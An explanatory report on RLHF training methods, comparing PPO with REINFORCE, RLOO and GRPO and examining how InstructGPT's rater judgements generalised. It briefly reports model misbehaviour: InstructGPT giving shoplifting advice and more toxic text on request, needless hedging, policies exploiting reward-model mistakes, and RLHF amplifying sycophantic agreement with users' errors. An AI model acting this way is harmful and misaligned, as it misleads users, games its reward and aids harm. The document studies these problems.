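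The demands of the task explain why the team chose a policy gradient method with some limit on its steps, but not why it chose PPO in particular. The team most likely did so because OpenAI already had a fast, familiar implementation that worked on other problems. Stiennon and colleagues kept PPO for their work on summaries, Ouyang and colleagues kept it for InstructGPT, and other developers copied their approach. This was sensible engineering, but PPO became the standard before anyone had shown that training a language model required all of PPO's parts.

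### Does a chatbot need clipping and a value model?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that chatbot training mostly does not need PPO's protections against unstable updates. A robot policy that starts at random gets very noisy information from each batch, because an occasional lucky success can dominate the update. PPO's value model reduces the noise, and clipping prevents large steps from doing damage. A chatbot that has been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning starts in a much better position. It could write any of about 100,000 tokens next, but gives nearly all the probability to a few sensible ones. The team, mostly at the company Cohere, therefore expected the updates to be steady enough with less protection.

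They first removed PPO's parts one at a time. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off did not meaningfully change the reward. Removing the probability ratio as well slightly improved the results, if anything. The clipping result agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found when they varied the clipping range.

They then varied λ, which sets how much a token's credit relies on the value model's later predictions. The reward rose with each increase, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. At λ = 1, the value model supplies only a baseline.

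Their last objection was to treating each token as a separate action. The reward model doesn't score partial answers, and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens apart from the policy's own choices, so the whole answer might as well be a single action. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods make this simplification. It turns the problem into what statisticians call a contextual bandit, where the policy sees a question, chooses an answer and receives a reward.

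REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, handles this simpler problem. It multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token's gradient is multiplied by the same number. The baseline can simply be the average of all rewards so far in training, which needs no value model.

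Ahmadian and colleagues compared the algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on both tasks, and Meta's Llama, with 7 billion, on the dialogue. In each setting, every method started from the same SFT model, and the methods that used a reward model shared one. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the answers in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a version of REINFORCE that samples several answers to each prompt.

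| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, with an average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE matched or beat the plain policy gradient in all three columns without a learned baseline. This is good evidence that a value model did not improve results enough to justify the extra computation in these runs. RLOO did best, but it also took more time to sample answers.

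Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their experiment. They used GPT-4 as the judge without checking its verdicts against people's, and they did not study overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. They argue against clipping and the value model, but they kept the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts, throughout the experiment because the text became less coherent without it.

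### Scoring answers against one another

RLOO replaces the value model with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers, with rewards of 1.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 after the KL penalty. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other three. The first answer's baseline is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.57, so its advantage is 1.5 − 0.57 = 0.93.

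| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.83 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.03 | −0.93 | −1.4 |

The policy then becomes more likely to write A, slightly more likely to write B, and less likely to write C and D. Each answer's baseline excludes its own reward because subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the baseline does not depend on that answer.

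RLOO also cancels the arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores for each question, because all four answers to a question have the same offset. PPO's value model has to learn that offset, and subtracting the average reward over all of training does not remove it.

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in a paper on mathematics, uses the same idea inside PPO's clipped objective. For each prompt it works as follows:

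1. The current policy writes a group of answers.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores each one.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage.
5. The policy trains on these advantages with PPO's probability ratio and clipping, minus a KL penalty that GRPO puts directly in the loss instead of in the reward.

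If the four rewards in the table are plain scores, their average is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so A's advantage is (1.5 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 1.4. GRPO includes an answer's own score in the average, while RLOO leaves it out. Lambert shows that leaving it out only multiplies the gap between the score and the group average by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of answers. With four answers, the factor is 4/3 for every answer.

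Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Suppose a program marks 16 answers to a maths problem as right (1) or wrong (0). If half are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1. If only one is right, it gets 3.9, so the policy learns a lot from a rare success. If 15 are right, the one wrong answer gets −3.9. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

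With a learned reward model, the division can also enlarge noise. Four answers with scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 are practically equal, but the second would get an advantage of 1.4, the same as A in the table. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its advantages match RLOO's apart from the constant factor. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to very hard problems that the policy solved only once or twice, which may be the ones worth learning from.

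Other successors change the clipping. GRPO, like PPO, calculates a probability ratio for each token, and in long answers a few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate the update or lose their gradient. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) calculates one ratio for the whole answer, using the geometric mean of the token ratios. For example, three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.9 have a geometric mean of 1.07, which is within the usual limits, even though 1.5 is far outside them.

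Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) keeps a ratio for each token but uses it only as a capped weight, so every token still affects the update. According to Lambert, both methods came from organisations training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token and have especially unstable ratios. The methods may make little difference to smaller models.

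### The case for keeping a value model

Ahmadian and colleagues may not have compared their alternatives with PPO at its best. In the Llama dialogue runs, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, while the plain policy gradient's averaged 39 and RLOO's with four samples about 61. A policy that replies in a dozen words will lose many comparisons with full answers, whatever algorithm trained it. The 20-point difference in win rate between PPO and the plain policy gradient is also odd. The plain policy gradient is PPO at λ = 1 without the ratio and clipping, and clipping rarely had any effect, so it can hardly explain the difference. A badly tuned run or a poor value model seems a more likely explanation.

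*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* showed that PPO can do well on the same kind of task, in this case writing summaries, if engineers take enough care. This suggests that a comparison can depend heavily on who sets up the baseline, though it does not prove that PPO beats RLOO.

The results for λ are also ambiguous. At λ = 0, a token's credit comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions, so if low λ gives bad results, the cause may be bad predictions rather than low λ itself. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* supports this reading, since it found that ordinary value models start out inaccurate. Its reward model for partial answers is one possible fix.

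A better value model would be most useful for long answers. RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same credit. If a 5,000-token solution contains one insightful step and several pointless detours but reaches the right result, training makes the detours more likely too. This should average out over many samples, since detours also appear in failed solutions, but an accurate value model could identify the good step from one solution.

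An accurate value model is difficult to get. Lambert writes that GRPO drops the value model because this saves the memory of another network, and because researchers have not established how best to train a value model from a language model. In the example of four models with 7 billion parameters each, dropping it saves 14 of the 56 gigabytes of weights, plus the extra memory needed to train it.

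DeepSeek had trouble with related ideas when it developed R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, describes two failed attempts. The developers tried to reward individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. They also tried using a value model to guide a search through possible solutions, but the model was hard to train. Both attempts depended on judging unfinished work, as PPO's value model does, though neither tested PPO itself.

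On present evidence, Ahmadian and colleagues were right that a chatbot can learn well from a reward model without a value model, at least when its answers are short. They did not show that a good value model would be useless, and it is less settled whether one is needed for long reasoning.

### What laboratories use now

Developers now run reinforcement learning on two kinds of reward. For tone, helpfulness and much of what people want from conversation, the reward still comes from learned preferences. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on the code. Training on this second kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No rater judges the answers, so its successes are little evidence of how human judgements extend to new questions.

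Any of the algorithms in this section can use either kind of reward. GRPO became popular alongside checkable answers partly because checking takes little computation, which makes it practical to sample a large group for each problem. PPO is still used with checkable answers too. Tülu 3, whose recipe is public, used it for checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts, and started the value model as a copy of a reward model, as InstructGPT had done. For training on preferences, Liu and colleagues still described PPO in 2026 as one of the most widely adopted methods.

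DeepSeek has used both kinds of reward. It trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, using GRPO with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because the policy might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes in long training runs. Such rules cannot be used to judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so R1's final training stage combined rules for checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

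For its V4 models of 2026, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in different fields with SFT and GRPO, then merged them through on-policy distillation, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. The final model, or student, writes its own answers, and more than ten specialists act as its teachers. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and those of the relevant specialists. The student gets no reward in this step, but learns what the specialists learned from rewards through their token probabilities.

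DeepSeek also changed how it obtains judgements by training V4 to judge answers as well as write them, so that the model could reason before giving a score. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this needed only a small and varied set of human annotations. Much of the extension from a few human judgements to other answers therefore comes from the trained model, whichever reinforcement learning algorithm is used.

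Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a somewhat different method to train its Kimi models. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses their training objective, which in Kimi K2 uses the average reward as a baseline, much as GRPO does. For both Kimi K1.5 and K2, Moonshot also replaced the reference model with the current policy as training went on. The penalty for departing from the reference model then works more like clipping, because it slows changes to the policy without keeping it close to where it started.

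Lambert finds the same general pattern of specialists and merging at several other developers. Xiaomi documented it first, in MiMo-V2-Flash. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten, merged in two rounds. The Chinese model GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before merging. Lambert stresses that recipes still vary widely. Penalties for drifting from the reference model have become less common as training on checkable answers has grown, and many developers of reasoning models turn them off.

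Most of these detailed accounts come from companies that release their models' weights. Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. The only detail Lambert gives about the training of ChatGPT and Claude is that by 2026 it involves many rounds. PPO may still be part of those rounds, but we can't tell from what has been published.

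## How far did the judgements of 40 raters carry in InstructGPT?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contractors. The judgements carried over well to prompts from new customers and to new raters hired through the same companies. A few examples suggest that they also carried over to programming questions and to languages other than English, both rare in the training data. The training also made the model worse at some other tasks until the researchers changed the method. The researchers measured the gain from the whole procedure, but not how much of it was due to PPO.

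### The prompts and the raters

In early 2021 OpenAI let customers try a first version of InstructGPT, trained only on example answers, on a web page called the Playground. OpenAI notified them there that it might train future models on their prompts. Most of the prompts Ouyang and colleagues used came from this page. Customers had seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so the raters had to write the first prompts themselves.

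The researchers removed near-duplicates, took no more than about 200 prompts from any customer, and built three datasets.

| Training stage | What people supplied | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A written answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

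Only 11% of the SFT prompts came from customers, compared with 80% of the reward model prompts and all of the PPO prompts. Many of the raters' prompts were also similar, because the team often made several from one instruction by changing its worked examples.

Customers asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, in about 46% of their prompts. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and summarising 4%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

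The team hired the raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so the raters' judgements partly reflected the researchers' own.

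The raters' instructions changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

### From rankings to a trained policy

The 33,207 rankings each contained 6 to 36 pairs of answers, for a total of about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. These comparisons overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training rankings at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

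The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The reward model then needs to evaluate each answer only once, and every prompt has equal weight, no matter how many answers the rater ranked.

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. The largest policy was therefore about 29 times the size of the model that scored its answers. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted the raters' choices better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more computation.

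During PPO, each policy wrote about 256,000 answers, or roughly eight for each prompt. The KL penalty had a weight β of 0.02. Raters rated models highest when β was between 0.01 and 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

### New customers

The researchers split the data by customer, so nobody whose prompts were in the test set had contributed to the training data. Customers often send many similar requests, so splitting by prompt might have put slight variations on training prompts in the test set.

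On the test prompts, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

GPT-3 did better when the researchers put text before each prompt to show it how to follow instructions (few-shot prompting). Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text, and they used the one with the highest reward model score. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, so a good prompt could produce part of the improvement without any training, but not most of it.

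These test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers wrote them for an earlier version of it. The team therefore also tested the models on prompts that customers sent to GPT-3, many of which were unfinished texts for the model to continue. The results were similar.

The kind of training data also mattered. The team trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, both public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from far fewer prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because the public collections are weighted towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

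This is strong evidence that the training carried over to new requests of familiar kinds. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds, because the new customers used the same service for much the same purposes.

### New raters

The team hired new raters, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, to find out whether the model had learned only the tastes of the original raters. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones.

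In a second experiment, the researchers divided the original raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters in the group left out of training, compared with 72.4% for raters in the groups used for training. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new raters.

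Both accuracies are close to the 73% rate at which raters agreed with one another, but a model can exceed that rate. Suppose that for every pair of answers, five out of six raters prefer the same answer. Two raters chosen at random would then agree 72% of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a random rater's choice 83% of the time. A better reward model might therefore have predicted considerably more of the raters' choices.

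In both experiments, the new people resembled the old ones. The five groups had all passed the same screening test and followed guidance from the same researchers. The newly hired raters came from the same two companies as the originals. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the models, acknowledges that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on questions that divide people.

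### Rare kinds of task

Ouyang and colleagues also tried InstructGPT on tasks that were rare in its training data. They asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When they asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English.

In another example, the models were shown a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. InstructGPT explained that the list stored values used in the calculation, which was nearly right. GPT-3 could also answer this question, but only about half the time.

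These examples are encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers chose prompts that illustrated the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred, although they did not select the best answers. The training data also contained small amounts of French, Swedish and at least 18 other languages. The examples compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so the change may have come from SFT rather than PPO.

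GPT-3 had already learned French and programming in pretraining. The tendency to treat a prompt as a request, learned in fine-tuning, probably carried over to both. The amount of computation used in each stage supports this view. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while SFT took 4.9 and PPO took 60. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

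TruthfulQA, a public set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models, provides some numerical evidence. In human evaluations, most of the PPO models gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3, without being instructed to be truthful, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse. Automatic scoring showed much larger gains, but according to Ouyang and colleagues, two of the test's creators pointed out that it overstated them.

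### Lower scores on other tasks

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, because developers give up some of the model's ability in exchange for the behaviour they want. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, which were given a few worked examples before every question. The team used PPO-ptx, a modified version of PPO, for the final InstructGPT models.

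| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the loss may come from style. The first three tests compare the model's words with a reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence can lose marks for its extra words.

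Strengthening the KL penalty did not restore the smallest model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, even when the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value and used the original GPT-3 as the reference model. The reward also fell sharply. The scores probably did not recover because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, few of which resemble these tests. It does not directly prevent the policy from changing on other kinds of text.

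PPO-ptx instead mixes some of GPT-3's original training into PPO. It maximises

average over sampled answers of [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] + c · average over pretraining texts of log π(z),

where x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The first part is the usual PPO objective, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The second part rewards the policy for giving a high probability to ordinary text, as in pretraining. The weight c was 27.8. (The paper calls it γ, but it is unrelated to the discount factor.) For every answer that the policy wrote, the program also trained it on eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time.

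The change recovered most of the lost scores and had little effect on raters' preferences, but some losses remained on DROP and translation. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining data can bring back unwanted behaviour because it contains examples of that behaviour.

### Failures that remained

InstructGPT sometimes answered as if a false premise were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it responded that there was no clear answer but many theories, and described several. It also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it responded that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. It performed worse when a request contained several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

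Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the first two failures have different causes. Few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn how to handle them. The researchers also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which may have taught the reward model to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious.

The model also followed harmful instructions. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. The same tendency appeared in a test where a program scored the models' sentence completions for toxicity from 0 to 1.

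| Instruction given to the model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

The training made the model more responsive to instructions, good or bad, as expected, since raters had put helpfulness first. It did not make the model less toxic in general.

### How much of the gain came from PPO?

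Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest SFT model 73% of the time. The two models differed in several ways besides PPO, so this figure doesn't isolate PPO's effect.

The most important difference is that InstructGPT learned from the 33,000 rankings through the reward model, whereas the SFT model trained only on written answers. InstructGPT also trained on 31,000 customer prompts, while nearly nine-tenths of the SFT model's prompts came from raters. The SFT model had gone through the example answers 16 times, but the PPO runs started from a separate model that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

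The rankings had a small influence on the SFT model, because the researchers used the reward model's scores to decide which version of it to keep. But the comparison still cannot separate the value of the algorithm from that of the extra human judgements. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to use the same rankings with another method, such as training the SFT model to imitate the top-ranked answers. They mention such methods as something to explore.

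When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a footnote stated that the models available to customers had learned from the same human feedback through a "slightly different" training method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports OpenAI's later disclosure that it had trained one of these models, text-davinci-002, to imitate human-written answers and model answers that raters had given 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives a similar account and adds that the next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO.

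The post's author and many others had for months attributed the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. Early observations of "InstructGPT" may therefore not be evidence about PPO. Comparing the two products would not isolate PPO's effect either, because outsiders do not know exactly what data each model was trained on.

### Whose judgements were they?

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a specific group of people, and do not claim it was the right group. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The customers, who also influenced the model through their prompts, were not typical of the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.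 The raters had to guess what these customers wanted, usually without knowing what the answer was for.

A different group of raters might have produced a different model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites later research in which the raters' demographics and the way developers handled disagreements changed how the trained model behaved. Liu and colleagues describe newer reward models that can score the same answer differently for different people or groups, whereas InstructGPT's reward model gave each answer one score regardless of who was asking.

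Some ratings may not express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rater may hold a stable view, form a weak one while doing the task, or pick an answer only because the task requires one. The recorded rating looks the same in all three cases. Asking several people to compare the same answers would at least have shown where they disagreed, but to save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one rater's judgement for most comparisons.

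## How can ratings of some answers shape replies to questions nobody rated?

The reward model learns patterns in raters' comparisons of answers and uses them to score answers that no rater has seen, including answers to new questions. PPO then adjusts the policy to raise those scores. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every question, this also changes its replies to questions not used in training.

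### Three distances from the ratings

Suppose raters compare two answers to "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and prefer the one that gives the steps in order. The table shows how this judgement could affect three other answers.

| Answer | Did raters compare answers to this question? | Did the policy answer it during PPO? | Link to the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new answer about the carpet | Yes | Yes | The reward model's score |
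| An answer to "How do I bleed a radiator?" | No | Yes | The reward model's score |
| An answer to "How do I repot an orchid?" | No | No | The policy's shared parameters |

The policy writes new answers in every round, so even on the carpet question the reward model nearly always scores text that no rater has read. Questions like the one about the radiator are also common in training, since none of InstructGPT's PPO prompts needed a rating. After release, almost every question is like the one about the orchid. Developers usually don't run the reward model at that point, so the reply can only benefit from what the policy learned on other questions.

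### How the reward model scores answers nobody rated

Write φ(x, y) for the list of numbers from which the reward model calculates its score, and w for their weights. If training adjusts only the weights, as Liu and colleagues explain, fitting them is a logistic regression on the difference between two lists:

P(A beats B) = σ( w · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)] ).

Suppose one number in the list is high whenever an answer gives its steps in order, whatever the subject. If raters prefer orderly answers about carpets, training increases the weight on that number, so orderly answers about radiators score higher too. The lists come from a pretrained language model, so how well the reward model scores answers on new subjects depends largely on whether pretraining produced numbers that mean the same thing across subjects. In practice, training usually adjusts the whole network, so the lists change as well,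 but training starts with the lists that pretraining produced.

The formula also shows a limit on how far ratings can extend to new questions. If the answers that raters compared never differed in some respect, such as whether they cited sources, the difference in the number representing it is always zero, so the comparisons cannot determine that number's weight.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the gap between a policy's results on its training data and on new data. They assume a linear reward model and data that cover the key features. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The guarantee does not hold if a new kind of question depends on features that the data did not cover.

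A reward model trained on preferences in one subject can predict preferences in very different ones. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from public forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. One model learned from 800,000 pairs of answers, all from the mathematics section of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It correctly predicted 62.9% of users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. A model trained on StackExchange as a whole predicted 62.8%, and ArmoRM, an existing general-purpose reward model, predicted 60.2%.

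These accuracies are not high, but training only on mathematics did not lower accuracy on this test. People voting on proofs probably reward qualities, such as clarity and completeness, that people also want in other answers. A model trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit reached only 55.1%, so the choice of community mattered more than the subject.

### What more comparisons add

With a fixed number of ratings, developers can cover more questions or rate more answers to each of fewer questions. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared these options using about 11,000 mathematics questions. In one set of runs, they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting with an eighth of them.

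One experiment compared reward models trained on the same number of examples but different numbers of questions. For instance, 55,000 examples could consist of 5 solutions to every question or 40 solutions to an eighth of them. The models trained on more questions were better at picking the best of 4 or 64 answers to new problems. This makes sense, because a fortieth solution to the same problem tends to repeat what the earlier ones contained. However, the solutions were labelled right or wrong rather than rated by human preference, and the experiment covered only mathematics.

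*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how quickly the benefit of extra questions grows. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the raters. It judged 300 pairs of answers to each of up to 1,000 varied prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts, and scored those picks with the large model.

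The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600, which covers only two prompts, to 300,000. The best improvement on the new prompts closely followed the curve a + b√(log M). On that curve, half of the increase between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

Aouad and colleagues explain the curve with a simple mathematical model. The quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. They prove that the average improvement then cannot exceed

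σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With a divergence of 2, even unlimited comparisons cannot raise average quality by more than two standard deviations. With few comparisons, the second term is the smaller, and allowing more divergence brings no further gain. Developers should therefore let the policy drift further as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

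This proof does not cover how a model learns patterns, so it cannot explain why rating an answer about carpets improves answers about radiators. The experiments used simulated raters and did not train a policy. They are better evidence for diminishing returns than for any particular setting of the KL penalty in PPO.

More data may not improve some kinds of judgement at all. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more training, the models got steadily better at spotting planted errors and well-written but irrelevant answers. Mainly the larger models improved on questions with a definite right answer.

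More data did not clearly improve the reward models' results on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' scores came to depend less on style, while the judgements in some of those tests favoured longer or richer answers. If so, more StackExchange votes would not help, because the site's users have different tastes from the people whose judgements the tests use.

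### What training does with the scores

Once the reward model has scored the answers to a prompt, an exact formula gives the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. For a single prompt x, the policy must maximise

Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

with the sum running over every possible answer y. Define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each of the reference model's by an exponential of the score:

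π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

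Suppose a user states a wrong date, and the reference model corrects it 40% of the time and agrees the other 60%. The reward model scores a correction 1 and agreement 0, and β is 0.5. The weight for correction is then 0.4 × e², or 2.96, and the weight for agreement stays at 0.6. Corrections therefore rise to 2.96 / 3.56, or about 83% of replies.

The best policy corrects 83% of errors, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. At 83%, the divergence is 0.39 and the objective is 0.83 − 0.5 × 0.39, or 0.63. At 100%, the reward would rise to 1, but the divergence would rise to 0.92 and the objective would fall to 0.54.

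The result depends heavily on how often the reference model already gives the better answer, as the table shows for the same scores.

| Corrections by the reference model | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

As the first row shows, training on this objective only reweights answers the model could already give. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula to study agreement with users' mistakes. It shows that the change in a behaviour's rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's rate, so nothing changes if the model always or never behaves that way. The formula applies equally to bad preferences. If the reward model gave the point to agreement instead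 of correction, corrections would fall from 40% to 8%.

The formula helps explain why one preference can affect unrated questions unevenly. A reward model might reward corrections equally in history and chemistry. But if the reference model often corrects errors about dates and hardly ever corrects errors about compounds, training will change its history answers far more.

Real training runs don't compute π* directly because, as Zeng and colleagues note, an exact calculation requires knowing every available answer. PPO instead approximates π* from samples. According to Shapira and colleagues, the approximation should be close if the run continues nearly to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Developers often stop earlier, so the resulting model also depends on how quickly training moves it towards π*.

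### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give the policy little to learn from. If the answers the policy is likely to generate all have nearly the same score, their advantages in PPO are close to zero.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. For two possible answers it is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of one answer and d is the gap between their scores. In the example with the wrong date, it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1², or 0.24. If the correction scored only 0.01 more than agreement, the ranking would be just as accurate, but the variance would be 10,000 times smaller.

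The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the variance. In the example, this minimum time becomes about 22 times as long.

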